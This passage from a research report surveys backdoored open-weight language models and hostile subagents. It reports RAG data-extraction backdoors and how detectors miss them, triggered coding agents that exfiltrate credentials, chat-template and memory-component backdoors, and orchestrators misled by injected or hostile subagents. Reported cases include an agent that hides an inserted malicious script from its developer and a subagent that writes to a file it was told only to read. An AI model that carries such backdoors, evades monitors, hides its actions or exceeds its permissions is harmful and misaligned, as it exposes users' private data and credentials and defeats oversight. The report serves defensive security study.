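RAGLeak succeeded about as often as the word-for-word backdoor and much more often than the paraphrasing one. The success rates for code overstate the backdoor's effect, because the unmodified generators also "succeeded" more than 40% of the time. Code that does similar jobs tends to look similar, so an answer can resemble the retrieved examples without copying them. The backdoor added 43 to 46 percentage points to the unmodified generators' rate.

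A successful attack may recover only part of the private text. The average ROUGE-L score was 0.86 to 0.91 for medical text but only 0.63 to 0.68 for emails.

On questions without the trigger, the tampered generators scored within 0.03 of the originals for answer quality, on scales with a maximum of 1. When the researchers repeated the test on smaller and larger models, the biggest drop was 0.05, for an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model answering questions about emails. As with the tampered retrievers, an ordinary quality test would give a builder little reason to suspect tampering.

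Further training on clean data did not remove the backdoor either. Success on medical text fell by at most 2 points, and on emails and code it remained between 54% and 86%. The clean training did reduce how much code the attacker recovered from Qwen, lowering the average ROUGE-L score from 0.87 to 0.60.

### The 2024 extraction backdoors

Peng and colleagues (2024) studied a weaker attacker, who could add poisoned examples to the data used to fine-tune a generator but did not control the training. With 5% of the data poisoned, word-for-word extraction succeeded on average 82% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, 97% on Qwen2.5-7B and 94% on Gemma-2B, across four sets of medical questions. Llama's average was lower because the rate was only 31% on one set, though it was above 98% on the other three.

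Peng and colleagues tested the paraphrasing version on Gemma-2B, where it succeeded 64% of the time. They counted an attack as successful if it extracted at least one of the three retrieved documents, judging by the names and terms that the output preserved. Their rates therefore cannot be compared directly with those of Chen and colleagues.

They also found that the backdoor made the generator easier for other people to attack. On one of the question sets, they tried three known prompt injections that didn't contain the trigger. These succeeded 0.2% to 1% of the time on the original Gemma-2B and 16% to 19% of the time on the backdoored version. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't explain the increase, because the injections succeeded at most 0.6% of the time on a version fine-tuned without the backdoor.

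Peng and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples strengthened the model's general tendency to repeat retrieved text. If so, a victim is exposed to anyone who tries a common prompt injection, as well as to the attacker who knows the trigger. Peng and colleagues measured this on one small model, and Chen and colleagues do not report a similar test for RAGLeak.

### Why a search for copied text is not enough

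Chen and colleagues tested three detectors against the attacks. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded, with ranges across all generators and collections.

| Detector | What it looks for | Word-for-word backdoor | Paraphrasing backdoor | RAGLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63–100% | 10–77% | 58–100% |
| Similarity filter | Answers that copy retrieved text | 0% | 0% | 58–100% |
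| SelfDefend | Questions that seem hostile | 63–97% | 10–74% | 57–98% |
| CanaryRAG | Hidden markers from the documents | 0–12% | 0–23% | 57–99% |

The similarity filter and CanaryRAG stopped the word-for-word backdoor almost entirely, but no detector lowered RAGLeak's success rate by more than 10 percentage points in any setting.

The similarity filter was bound to catch every successful attack by the older backdoors, because it blocks any answer that scores above 0.5 on ROUGE-L and the researchers counted those attacks as successful only if their answers scored above 0.5. The filter would also block many legitimate answers about code, since 40% to 44% of the unmodified generators' answers exceeded the same limit.

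A leak can also fall below the limit without any disguise. Suppose one of the shop's private documents says, "The battery warranty covers faults for two years from purchase." A generator might write, "Battery faults are covered for two years after you buy." Each sentence has ten words, and the longest series of words they share in order is "battery … faults … for two years", which has five. The score is 2 × 5 / 20 = 0.5, so the answer passes even though it reveals the same fact. Peng and colleagues saw this weakness in a stricter test. Their filter blocked outputs that kept more than 95% of the names and terms in a document. It cut word-for-word extraction from 97% to zero, but paraphrased extraction only from 65% to 43%.

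Comparing meanings instead of words would not solve the problem. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* that a proper answer and a leak can be very close in meaning because both draw on the same documents. A review, *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), recommends using content filters as only one of several layers of protection.

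Xie and colleagues designed CanaryRAG to avoid such comparisons. It inserts meaningless markers into the retrieved documents and stops any answer that contains one. It also sends the generator a second request that should make it reveal the markers, and treats their absence as a sign of evasion. In the researchers' own tests, CanaryRAG raised false alarms on at most 0.15% of ordinary questions and caught 95.6% of attempts by users who knew about the markers and asked for the output in an altered form.

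Those tests assumed a hostile user and an untampered generator. RAGLeak assumes a tampered generator, but the weak result is still surprising because a generator that disguises its output seems likely to fail the second request. Other researchers should repeat the test before builders draw firm conclusions about CanaryRAG.

SelfDefend did little against RAGLeak or the older backdoors because it reads only the question, which looks ordinary apart from the trigger. Instructions to a backdoored generator are also a poor defence. When Peng and colleagues told theirs not to repeat the retrieved text, word-for-word extraction fell only from 97% to 94.6%. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* that telling an untampered generator to withhold or summarise private text did reduce leaks to hostile users.

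### Checking whether the answer fits the question

If the generator answers a question about golf with a disguised document, the answer is clearly out of place, but only the attacker sees it, so no user will complain. Chen and colleagues therefore tried using a second model as an auditor, which reads the question and the answer and blocks answers that do not fit the question.

This check caught every leak when the auditor was OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5, and 94% to 100% of leaks when it was a separate copy of the generator's own model. For each question, using GPT-5.5 added about 1.1 seconds on average and cost 0.77 to 1.49 cents, or roughly $770 to $1,490 for 100,000 questions.

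These are the best detection results in the study, but Chen and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many honest answers the auditor would block. They also did not test an attacker who adapts to the check. A paraphrased leak might be harder to catch because it reads more like an answer. And if a company runs its generator locally for privacy, sending every question and answer to an outside auditor gives up some of that privacy.

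### How far the results carry

Chen and colleagues also tested generators with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the attack worked at every size. These models are still small compared with the strongest open-weight models. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed a related attack, in which the publisher of a backdoored model could later recover the private questions a customer had used to fine-tune it. In tests on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 questions without any knowledge of the customer's data. This makes it less likely that only very small models can hide such behavior, although this attack steals training data rather than retrieved documents.

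The attacker in RAGLeak poisons 40% of the training data. Such a large share is feasible because the attacker trains the generator and can choose all of the data. It would be a serious obstacle for someone who could only slip examples into another developer's dataset, as in the 2024 study.

The need for query access is a firmer limit. An attacker must be able to query the product to use the backdoor, and they receive only what the retriever returns for their questions. If the retriever gives each employee only documents that the employee may read, an employee learns nothing new from the leak. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) describes a test in which enforcing such rules in the database cut leaks between separate customers of a shared system from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. A public assistant that draws on internal documents is more exposed, because its users should see the answers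 but not the documents.

Chen and colleagues measured how often a triggered question leaks the retrieved documents, not how much of a collection an attacker could copy. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, offer a way to estimate the latter. They studied prompt injection and found that

share leaked ≈ share of questions that cause a leak × share of retrieved documents that are new

The maximum is the number of documents the attacker would get if every question leaked a full set of new ones. If an attacker asks 200 questions and the system retrieves three documents each time, the maximum is 600. If 73% of the questions cause a leak, as in RAGLeak's best main result on emails, and half of the retrieved documents are new, the attacker gets about 0.73 × 0.5 × 600 = 219 documents. The 50% is invented, and the formula may not hold exactly for a backdoor. Copying an archive of 100,000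 emails would still take many questions, which the company could limit or notice, but someone looking for one patient's record might need only a few.

Replacing the open generator with a closed one would remove this backdoor, but hostile questions can make unmodified closed models leak too. In *LeakDojo*, the most effective attack on a system with Enron emails reached 88.3% of the maximum on Gemini 3 Flash and 83.2% on GPT-5.1. Models that were better at following instructions tended to leak more. Unlike the backdoor, these attacks have to manipulate the model into leaking with a request that a filter may recognise.

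The generators in RAGLeak could only write answers, so the attacker had to ask for the data and read the reply. A backdoored generator that can use tools might be able to send data out through them, and a check on its answers would miss this.

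## Backdoored open models inside coding agents

A coding agent is a language model with tools. The developer describes a task to a program on their own computer, often called a harness. The harness sends the model the request and a list of the tools it may use. The model replies with a tool call, such as a request to open a file or run a command. The harness carries out the call and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code are two such harnesses.

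A backdoored model can do more damage in a coding agent than in RAGLeak, because it can run commands on the developer's computer without the attacker being present.

### Permissions that stay with the tool

The company that makes a harness usually sells closed models to run in it, but the harness may accept other models. According to the blog article *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* (2026), OpenAI's Codex CLI has built-in support for Ollama and LM Studio, two programs for running open-weight models locally. Developers can also connect it to any service that uses the same type of API. The risk extends beyond OpenAI's software. *Kerkoporta* (2026) tests backdoored models inside Claude Code, Codex and a third harness called Pi.

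The developer grants permissions to the harness, and whichever model runs in it can use them. Suppose the shop's developers have used a closed model for months and trust it enough to let it read the whole project, use the network and run commands without approval. To save money, they switch to an open-weight model that a stranger has adapted for their programming language. They change a setting or two, and the new model gets all the access the old one had.

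eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* lists the kinds of access that make a coding agent risky, including broad access to files, the command line, the network and stored credentials. It recommends that security teams check whether an agent inherits a developer's full credentials or runs under a restricted account. eWeek was discussing hostile project files, which the agent reads as data. The advice matters at least as much when the model itself is hostile, because such a model needs no outside text to mislead it.

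### Credential theft through Codex CLI

ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published in October 2026, describes a test of this kind of swap. The security company trained a backdoor into the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and ran the result in Codex CLI. The model handled ordinary requests normally, but when a request contained the trigger, its output instructed Codex to run a command that fetched a script from an address the attacker controlled. The script then sent the project's credentials to an outside server.

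The attacker in this scenario controls only the published model and that address. The victim installs the model and supplies everything else, including the credentials and the command line. Since the model contains the script's address rather than the script itself, the attacker could replace the script months later without changing the model. A builder who inspected the script at installation would not know what it might do later.

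In ProjectDiscovery's evaluation, the model issued the malicious command for all 50 prompts with the trigger, and made the correct tool call for all 50 without it. Fifty prompts is a small sample. A model that went wrong on 6% of ordinary prompts would still have a reasonable chance of getting through 50 of them without an error:

0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045

That is about one chance in 22, so the test cannot rule out an error rate of around 5%. The scores also count tool calls the model produced, not completed thefts. The company showed the theft itself in a recorded run through Codex.

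The whole project cost less than $50, and the version for Codex took about two and a half hours to train on one rented GPU. An earlier test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model suggests that a normal quality check would not reveal the backdoor. Even the most lightly poisoned version responded to the trigger 75% to 98% of the time, while its accuracy on ordinary tool calls stayed at 99% to 100%.

The altered Qwen model chose the command. Codex CLI is OpenAI's software, but the experiment didn't involve OpenAI's closed models, so it isn't evidence that a GPT model would leak credentials or that an outsider could plant a backdoor in one. It also doesn't reveal a bug in Codex, since a harness is meant to run the commands a model issues. In another installation, the outcome would depend on whether the harness requires approval before running a command, whether it allows network access, and which credentials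 are accessible.

The trigger in the test was a phrase that no developer would be likely to type by chance. A real attacker would need a phrase that comes up in the victim's work, and it would probably sometimes activate the backdoor when the attacker didn't intend it to. The model is also small and dates from 2024, so a team with demanding work might not choose it. ProjectDiscovery sells security testing and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the experiment is cheap enough for others to repeat.

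The "abliterated" models in ProjectDiscovery's title are open-weight models altered to stop refusing requests. ProjectDiscovery started from a regular Qwen model, but used the word because abliteration is the most common reason people download altered weights without checking them. Harabor, Ye and colleagues (*Ghost Hunt*) counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, most of them uploaded by individuals and some downloaded millions of times.

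The security specialist Schneier (2026), in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, called the experiment evidence of a problem and added that AI systems are exposed to every supply-chain attack that affects regular software. One reader of his blog asked whether a tampered model is any worse than a downloaded program that nobody has compared with a trusted copy. Another replied that it is, because an analyst can trace what a program does step by step, but a model's weights contain no such steps. Both are partly right. An exact copy of a known model can be checked against a trusted copy, but a fine-tuned version has no trusted copy to match, so the difficulty of reading its weights makes tampering harder to detect.

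### Other ways into the weights

ProjectDiscovery's victim downloads a model that already contains the backdoor, but a victim can also train one in unknowingly. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a November article from Microsoft's security researchers and AI Red Team, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Poisoned datasets can affect even companies that never install a stranger's model. For example, a team might fine-tune a genuine model from its original maker on a public collection of coding examples that an attacker has contributed to. Clop and Teglia's attack on retrievers worked similarly. A company that records the source of each model, but not of each dataset, would have no record of how the backdoor got in.

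Another Microsoft project, Lazarus, needed no training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that an attacker could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small computing units inside a model. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the edited agent runs the attacker's command when the trigger appears. Microsoft also found that frontier agents could spot the unusual edits.

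An attacker might backdoor a model before its maker releases it, by poisoning the pretraining data. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this by training Qwen3 models of three sizes from scratch on data that was 0.1% poisoned text. Zhang then trained each model on clean data to act as a command-line agent. When the trigger was present, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time. The attack succeeded more often on larger models, and it still had some effect when only 0.0005% of the pretraining data was poisoned.

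A backdoor from pretraining would be in the official release, so a customer who confirmed that the file came from the real maker would still install it. Developers of closed models also train on text from the web, so the same problem could in principle affect their models. But Zhang tested only small Qwen models, and larger developers may filter their data more thoroughly.

A backdoored model can also do harm through the code it writes. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada altered five open-weight models with different designs so that they inserted malicious code when working on particular software projects. Such code can reach everyone who later runs the software, whereas a stolen credential harms the developer first. Mada argues that the technique would work on virtually any model, but demonstrated it only on open-weight ones. Clean output is weak evidence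 that a model is safe, because a model backdoored this way would write normal code for any project it doesn't target.

### A backdoor in the chat template

A model file can contain a backdoor in its chat template even if every weight is genuine. A language model reads one continuous stream of text, and the chat template converts a conversation into that form. It marks where the developer's standing instructions end, where the user's message begins and where the model should reply. The template is a small program that can contain conditions and runs on every request, though users tend to think of it as formatting.

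In February 2026, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues) first showed how an attacker can misuse a model's chat template. The researchers work at the security company Pillar Security and at Fujitsu Research. The attacker downloads a genuine model, changes the template and republishes the file. When a user's message contains the trigger, the altered template adds a hidden instruction to the model's input, in the place reserved for the developer's instructions. Without the trigger, it produces exactly the same text as the genuine template.

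Many checks would miss this backdoor. Comparing the weights with the original would show no difference, and a scan for edited neurons would find nothing. A filter on user messages would check only what the user typed, because the template adds the instruction later. The altered files also passed all the automated security scans on Hugging Face.

The route is practical because volunteers, rather than the original makers, usually produce the quantised versions that people run. GGUF, the most common format for these versions, stores the weights and the template in the same file. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face but only 3,130 distinct templates, so comparing a template with known good ones should be much easier than inspecting weights.

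The researchers tested 18 open-weight models from seven families. With the trigger and an instruction to give plausible wrong answers, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Without the trigger, accuracy barely changed. Larger models were not reliably safer. With the trigger, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 got only 0.2% of its answers right. Fogel and colleagues think the attack works because models are good at following instructions. If so, better models may be easier to exploit. When they repeated the tests on three models with four programs for running them, the results changed by less than 5% on average.

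They then tested agents in 3,868 runs on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. The table shows how often an agent reached the attacker's goal on AgentDojo, which covers banking, office, messaging and travel tasks.

| Model | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.8% or less | 68.9% |
| Mistral-8B | 0.8% or less | 60.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.8% or less | 19.2% |

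Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before acting. In most runs where the attack failed, this reasoning either covered only the user's task or hit the token limit before it was complete, so the model's lower figure does not mean that it detected the attack. In every run where the attack succeeded, the reasoning mentioned the hidden instruction and gave it priority. Someone who read the reasoning could therefore have noticed the attack, even if the final reply looked normal.

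Defences against prompt injection helped little. One defence, which marks outside material as data, made no measurable difference on AgentDojo because the hidden instruction was not in that material. On Agent Security Bench, another defence cut the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then failed every legitimate task. Some models also choose the attacker's tool on Agent Security Bench without a backdoor. GPT-OSS-20B did so 17.2% of the time, so its rate of 33.5% with the trigger overstates the template's effect.

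The demonstration closest to a real coding job used OpenHands, an open-source coding platform, with the open-weight model CodeScout-14B. In five trials without the trigger, the agent built a web application with nothing unusual in it. In another five trials, the developer made a natural-sounding request that contained the trigger. The agent did the work but also added a line that loaded a script from the attacker's server. It didn't mention the line when it explained its work to the developer, and no part of OpenHands flagged it. When somebody opened the finished application, the script stole session credentials, including one that gave access to the developer's coding environment.

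In a similar test with a shopping agent, the attacker received the buyer's card details in all four triggered trials, and the purchase went through as usual. These demonstrations had few trials, but the benchmark runs support them. The tests included no closed models. A closed model's provider normally keeps and runs the template itself, so customers would not download an altered one.

### A backdoor in a model's built-in memory

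Some newer open-weight models have a component that acts as a built-in memory. It is part of the model's parameters and has nothing to do with retrieved documents or an agent's saved notes. As the model reads, the component uses short runs of words to look up learned vectors in a large table. A gate, which is a number between 0 and 1, then controls how strongly each vector affects the model's internal state. In simplified form:

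new state = old state + gate × retrieved vector

As a hypothetical example, suppose the state is (0.9, 0.1), where the first number favors refusing a request and the second favors answering it. If the retrieved vector is (−0.8, 0.8) and the gate is 0.05, the new state is (0.86, 0.14), and the model still refuses. If the gate is 0.9, the new state is (0.18, 0.82), and the model answers. A component designed to supply knowledge can therefore also change behavior.

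The same four researchers exploit this in *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, September 2026). The paper assumes an attacker who alters an open-weight model's memory component and republishes the model. The rest of the model, which they call the backbone, stays exactly as its maker released it.

The researchers first tested a tiny model with 14.2 million parameters on an artificial task of picking one of five tools. It picked the attacker's tool 96.6% of the time with the trigger and 0.1% of the time on matching inputs without it. To confirm that the memory was responsible, they restored the original retrieved vectors, which cut the attack's success rate to 0.15%. Closing the gates while the model processed the trigger cut it to 0.32%. Copying the altered memory's output into a clean model produced the same 96.6% success rate there.

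The larger test used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 176-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in August 2026. The backdoor was meant to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, so the test did not involve coding or tools. Fogel and colleagues used 115 held-out requests from HarmBench and 50 from AdvBench, two standard collections of such requests, and made a separate backdoored model for each collection. The table shows how often the model gave real help with a harmful request.

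| Condition | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0% |
| Original model, trigger | 3.5% | 0% |
| Backdoored model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0% |
| Backdoored model, trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The researchers had wrapped all of these requests in wording meant to get around refusals, but the original model nearly always resisted it. The backdoor worked less reliably than in the tiny model, but it changed only 0.019% of the parameters. It also carried over to new requests. With the trigger present, the model made for AdvBench complied with 45.0% of the HarmBench requests. Without the trigger, that model answered 84% of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87% for the original, a difference that would give a builder little reason for suspicion.

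Fogel and colleagues altered only the parameters that control how the model uses what it looks up, so a company that checked the backbone and the memory table would find both unchanged. They also built a tool that compares all the relevant files with a list signed by the model's publisher. The tool accepted the original Qwen model and rejected the tampered one, but it cannot detect a backdoor that was present before the publisher signed the list.

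For now, this route affects few products, because memory of this type first appeared in a large open-weight model in August. Fogel and colleagues say they aimed to show that such a backdoor can exist, not to estimate how common it is. They did not test a coding agent, so it is unclear how reliably an altered memory could make a large model issue a harmful command.

### From demonstrations to real use

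Researchers made the backdoors in these experiments themselves, so the success rates show how well a planted backdoor worked under test conditions. They don't show how many models on Hugging Face contain one. MITRE's July 2026 catalogue graded the poisoning of model weights as demonstrated, not realized. This is partly reassuring at best, because a company that lost credentials might blame a careless employee or a stolen password before it suspected the model.

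A company that mixes open and closed models might have an open model write code and a closed one review it. The experiments provide little evidence about whether a backdoored model could get past such a reviewer, because ProjectDiscovery connected its model directly to Codex with nothing in between, and Fogel and colleagues used OpenHands without adding a closed reviewer.

Whether a reviewer caught the attack would depend on what it saw and when. In the OpenHands demonstration, the malicious line was in the finished files, where a reviewer could notice that the application loads a script from an unknown server. A reviewer that read only the agent's summary would miss it. In the Codex demonstration, the command sent out the credentials as soon as it ran, so a reviewer would have to check each command before the harness ran it rather than wait for the finished code.

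The closest measured result is GPT-5.5's success as an auditor in RAGLeak, but the leaks there were plainly out of place. Web applications often load outside scripts for legitimate reasons, so one extra script would be harder to recognise as an attack.

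## A hostile subagent under a closed orchestrator

A closed model can also direct an open model's work instead of reviewing it afterwards. In this design, called orchestration, a lead model (the orchestrator) splits a task among other models (subagents) and acts on their reports. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found orchestration in eight of them, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

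One orchestrator can manage both open and closed models. In *MAS-Orchestra* (2026), the orchestrator's instructions list OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 nano and its open-weight gpt-oss-120b as possible subagents and introduce each with text from its official website.

When an orchestrator creates a subagent, it chooses the subagent's instructions, model, tools and accessible folders. *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a benchmark of how well models make these choices, warns that granting more access than the job needs is unsafe. The subagent then often works alone. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a project in which agents write computer-checked proofs, subagents cannot see the orchestrator's conversation.

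The orchestrator may see little of the subagent's work except the final report. Garg (2026) argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax* that the real value of a subagent is in keeping material out of the orchestrator's context. This is also a security weakness, because the orchestrator may have to judge a report without the evidence behind it.

Suppose the shop's assistant runs on a closed orchestrator, and an open-weight subagent reads the suppliers' warranty files. The subagent reports that a laptop's warranty has expired and recommends rejecting the claim. The orchestrator needs both the information and the recommendation. A model can reasonably ignore any instruction it finds in a retrieved document, but an orchestrator that ignored every recommendation from its subagents would be of little use.

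### Four subagents, one of them hostile

In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (September 2026), Mao, Qian and colleagues tested how orchestrators respond when one of four subagents gives dangerous advice. They built 1,890 tasks from 30 scenarios, such as a malicious add-on, a web page with hidden instructions or a poisoned memory file. They ran the tasks on 16 systems, each pairing one of eight orchestrators with one of three harnesses (OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi), and obtained 27,826 valid runs.

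One subagent in each task received a private instruction to ignore risks, pursue the attacker's goal or seek more control. The other three worked for the user, so they could contradict the hostile subagent. The orchestrator could not open or change files itself and had to authorise a subagent to do so.

The researchers also varied the identity the orchestrator saw for each subagent. The label could show the model's name, its tier ("frontier" or "efficient"), or whether the model belonged to the orchestrator's own family. The label was true in some tasks, false in others, and missing in the rest, but a false label did not change which model did the work.

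Two of the orchestrators, GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Luna, are closed OpenAI models. The others come from Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax, Chinese companies that publish the weights of many of their models. GPT-5.6-Sol sometimes directed only GPT-5.6 subagents and sometimes directed one GPT-5.6 subagent and three from the Chinese companies. The hostile subagent could therefore be an open-weight model under a closed orchestrator, but it was hostile because of its instructions, not because its weights had been altered.

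### One run with GPT-5.6-Sol

In one run, a user asked for a list of saved contacts, and GPT-5.6-Sol managed the subagents through Pi. An attacker had planted an instruction in a memory file to make a subagent change one of the phone numbers.

GPT-5.6-Sol told subagent A only to read the contacts. A changed a number in the file, then reported the altered list. Subagent B reread the file and flagged the number as unusual, but by then the file contained only the false version. GPT-5.6-Sol noted the problem, but still gave the user the altered number and did not restore the file.

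The order to read only was evidently not enforced, since subagent A could still write to the file. B's independent check partly succeeded, but it came too late to recover the original. When GPT-5.6-Sol did the same task in OpenCode, subagent A read the file without changing it and the user got the correct list.

### Rates by orchestrator

The study's main measure is how often the orchestrator still adopted the risky advice, or let it govern an action, when another subagent's evidence contradicted that advice. The average across the 16 systems was 72.0% of runs with such contradicting evidence. The last column of the table is a score from 0 to 100 for how harmful the final state was in OpenCode, not a percentage of runs.

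| Orchestrator | Acted on contradicted advice, OpenCode | Pi | OpenClaw | Harm score, OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 48.6% | 55.4% | – | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 75.1% | 53.1% | – | 27.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 92.0% | – | – | 12.6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | – | – | 13.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.0% | – | 66.7% | 17.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 86.1% | – | 57.7% | 34.3 |
| Minimax-M3 | 77.7% | 65.3% | 48.0% | 17.6 |
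| Minimax-M2.5 | 76.0% | 83.1% | 90.9% | 31.3 |

GPT-5.6-Sol had the lowest rate in OpenCode, but still acted on contradicted advice about half the time. The two Kimi models had the highest rates and the lowest harm scores. In one Kimi-K3 run that suggests how this can happen, the orchestrator gave the most weight to a subagent that recommended copying an untrusted code repository, but then refused to make the copy. Taking bad advice seriously is a weakness even when it causes no harm, but a smaller one than readers might conclude from the 92.0% rate.

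These rates may be based on few runs. Mao and colleagues counted 760 runs, about 3% of the total, in which the risky subagent kept its authority after being contradicted. If the main measure counts the same runs, only around a thousand runs in all contained a contradiction, and the rates for some systems could come from a few dozen runs or fewer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an AI model, judged the runs and agreed with human experts on this measure in 92.7% of a sample of 96.

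Contradictions were rare partly because orchestrators often consulted too few subagents to receive one. In OpenCode, 73.2% of tasks produced no evidence against any response when the orchestrator could choose how many subagents to consult, and 48.8% still produced none when it had to consult all four.

### Rates by displayed identity

False labels changed which subagents the orchestrator used and what it let them do. These figures combine the eight orchestrators in OpenCode.

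| Label | Outcome for the risky subagent | True label | False label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | The orchestrator obtained its response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Family | It received work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Family | Its response governed an action | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| Model name | The orchestrator called it first | 21.9% | 33.5% |
| Model name | It received work | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| Tier | The orchestrator called it first | 12.3% | 33.9% |
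| Tier | It received permissions | 13.9% | 19.2% |
| Tier | Its response governed an action | 14.6% | 18.5% |

The biggest change, from 25.9% to 74.6%, is hard to reconcile with the row below it, since a subagent that receives work would normally respond. The two measures probably cover different sets of tasks. The effects on permissions and actions are smaller, at 4 to 7 percentage points, but they matter more for security.

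The labels may not explain all of these differences. Each scenario has 63 tasks, which is the number of combinations of seven identity displays, three hostile goals and three rules on how many subagents to consult:

7 × 3 × 3 = 63

That allows only one of the four line-ups of subagent models in each combination, so the models could change along with the label, as they did in the paper's side-by-side examples. Changing only the label, while keeping the models, the goal and the hostile subagent's position fixed, would better isolate the label's effect.

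Mao and colleagues tested a defense with Minimax-M3 that proves to the orchestrator that each label is genuine. The harm score rose in all three harnesses, from 17.6 to 24.1 in OpenCode, and the proof may have made bad advice more convincing. Hiding the identities worked better on most measures, but final harm fell only in OpenClaw and rose slightly in OpenCode and Pi.

### Subagents that check their own work

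Mao and colleagues labelled 3,712 runs, 13% of the total across all systems, as cases in which a subagent that gave risky advice checked its own results. The category seems to also include checks by a second subagent running the same model. In their example, GPT-5.6-Sol assigned one subagent to do the work and another to check it, and both were separate calls to GPT-5.6-Luna.

In that run, the user first asked for a harmless rule to be added to the agent's memory file, and later for one that skipped permission checks on system folders. The checker confirmed both times that the text was correct and in the right place, but did not consider what the new rule would allow. When the user then asked to see a protected system file, both subagents advised against it and GPT-5.6-Sol refused. But the dangerous rule stayed in memory, where it could affect later sessions.

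Teaching slides from UT Austin recommend giving a reviewer a fresh context, because a model that can see its own earlier reasoning tends to agree with it. The checker here was a separate subagent and still missed the problem, so a useful check needs some independence but also has to ask the right question.

Including a subagent from a different model family than the orchestrator's may also help. When only subagents from the orchestrator's own family contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still preferred that response 24.0% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the contradiction came from another family. But the orchestrator had also called the risky subagent first much more often in the same-family cases, which may explain part of the gap.

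When the orchestrator consulted all four subagents and changed its decision before the first action, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks, compared with 56.5% when it changed its decision after that action. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained 96.1% of the time.

### Instructions that pass between agents

A subagent can also become hostile because of something it reads. In *OMNI-LEAK* (February 2026), Naik, Culligan and colleagues tested an orchestrator with two subagents, one that searched a staff database and one that sent emails. Only privileged users could reach the private part of the database, which held social security numbers.

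The attacker had no access to the private numbers but could place text in a public record. When a privileged user asked an ordinary question, the database subagent read the planted text and retrieved the private numbers. Its report then led the orchestrator to have another subagent email them to the attacker. The access controls worked as designed, because the request came from someone entitled to the data.

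Naik and colleagues tested five closed models, with 3,000 runs each. They reported the average number of user queries for each successful leak:

queries per leak = total runs / runs with a leak

When the same model filled every role, GPT-4.1 mini leaked once in every 4 to 9 queries, depending on the setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked once in every 9 to 20 queries, and GPT-4.1 once in every 17 to 56. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked, and o4-mini almost never did.

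The researchers then mixed the strongest and weakest models:

| Orchestrator | Subagents | Queries per leak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 mini | 6 to 16 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84 and 250 in two settings, no leaks in four |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks |

A strong orchestrator gave little protection when its subagents were weak. Naik and colleagues explain that GPT-4.1 mini reworded the planted instruction in its report, so Claude Sonnet 4 never saw the suspicious original. At one leak in 15 queries, 20 questions that brought up the planted record would have about a 75% chance of causing at least one leak, if each question carried the same independent risk:

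1 − (14/15)²⁰ ≈ 0.75

Of those covered here, this study comes closest to measuring a weaker component upstream of a stronger closed model. But GPT-4.1 mini is itself closed, nobody had tampered with it, and all five models have newer successors.

In *ACIARENA*, An, Li and colleagues (April 2026) studied how injected instructions spread through six widely used multi-agent systems. Not all of these have an orchestrator; in some, the agents debate or vote. The benchmark has 1,356 test cases. The researchers assumed one malicious agent in each system, and attackers could inject text into that agent's input, role description or messages.

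The results depended heavily on the task and the system. With GPT-4o mini, attacks meant to make the system do something the user hadn't asked for succeeded 7% to 28% of the time on maths problems. On programming tasks, they succeeded 20% of the time in the most resistant system, CAMEL, and 100% in two others. CAMEL solved only 14% of the programming tasks even without an attack, so some of its resistance may have come from failing to carry out instructions of any kind.

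An and colleagues found that systems with a critic, an agent that challenges the others, were generally more secure. A standard prompt-injection detector did not reduce these attacks in any of the three systems they tried it on. They suggest that a malicious agent's messages can look like normal work because the other agents already expect to act on them. The study covered only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B, all now old.

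### What a new subagent inherits

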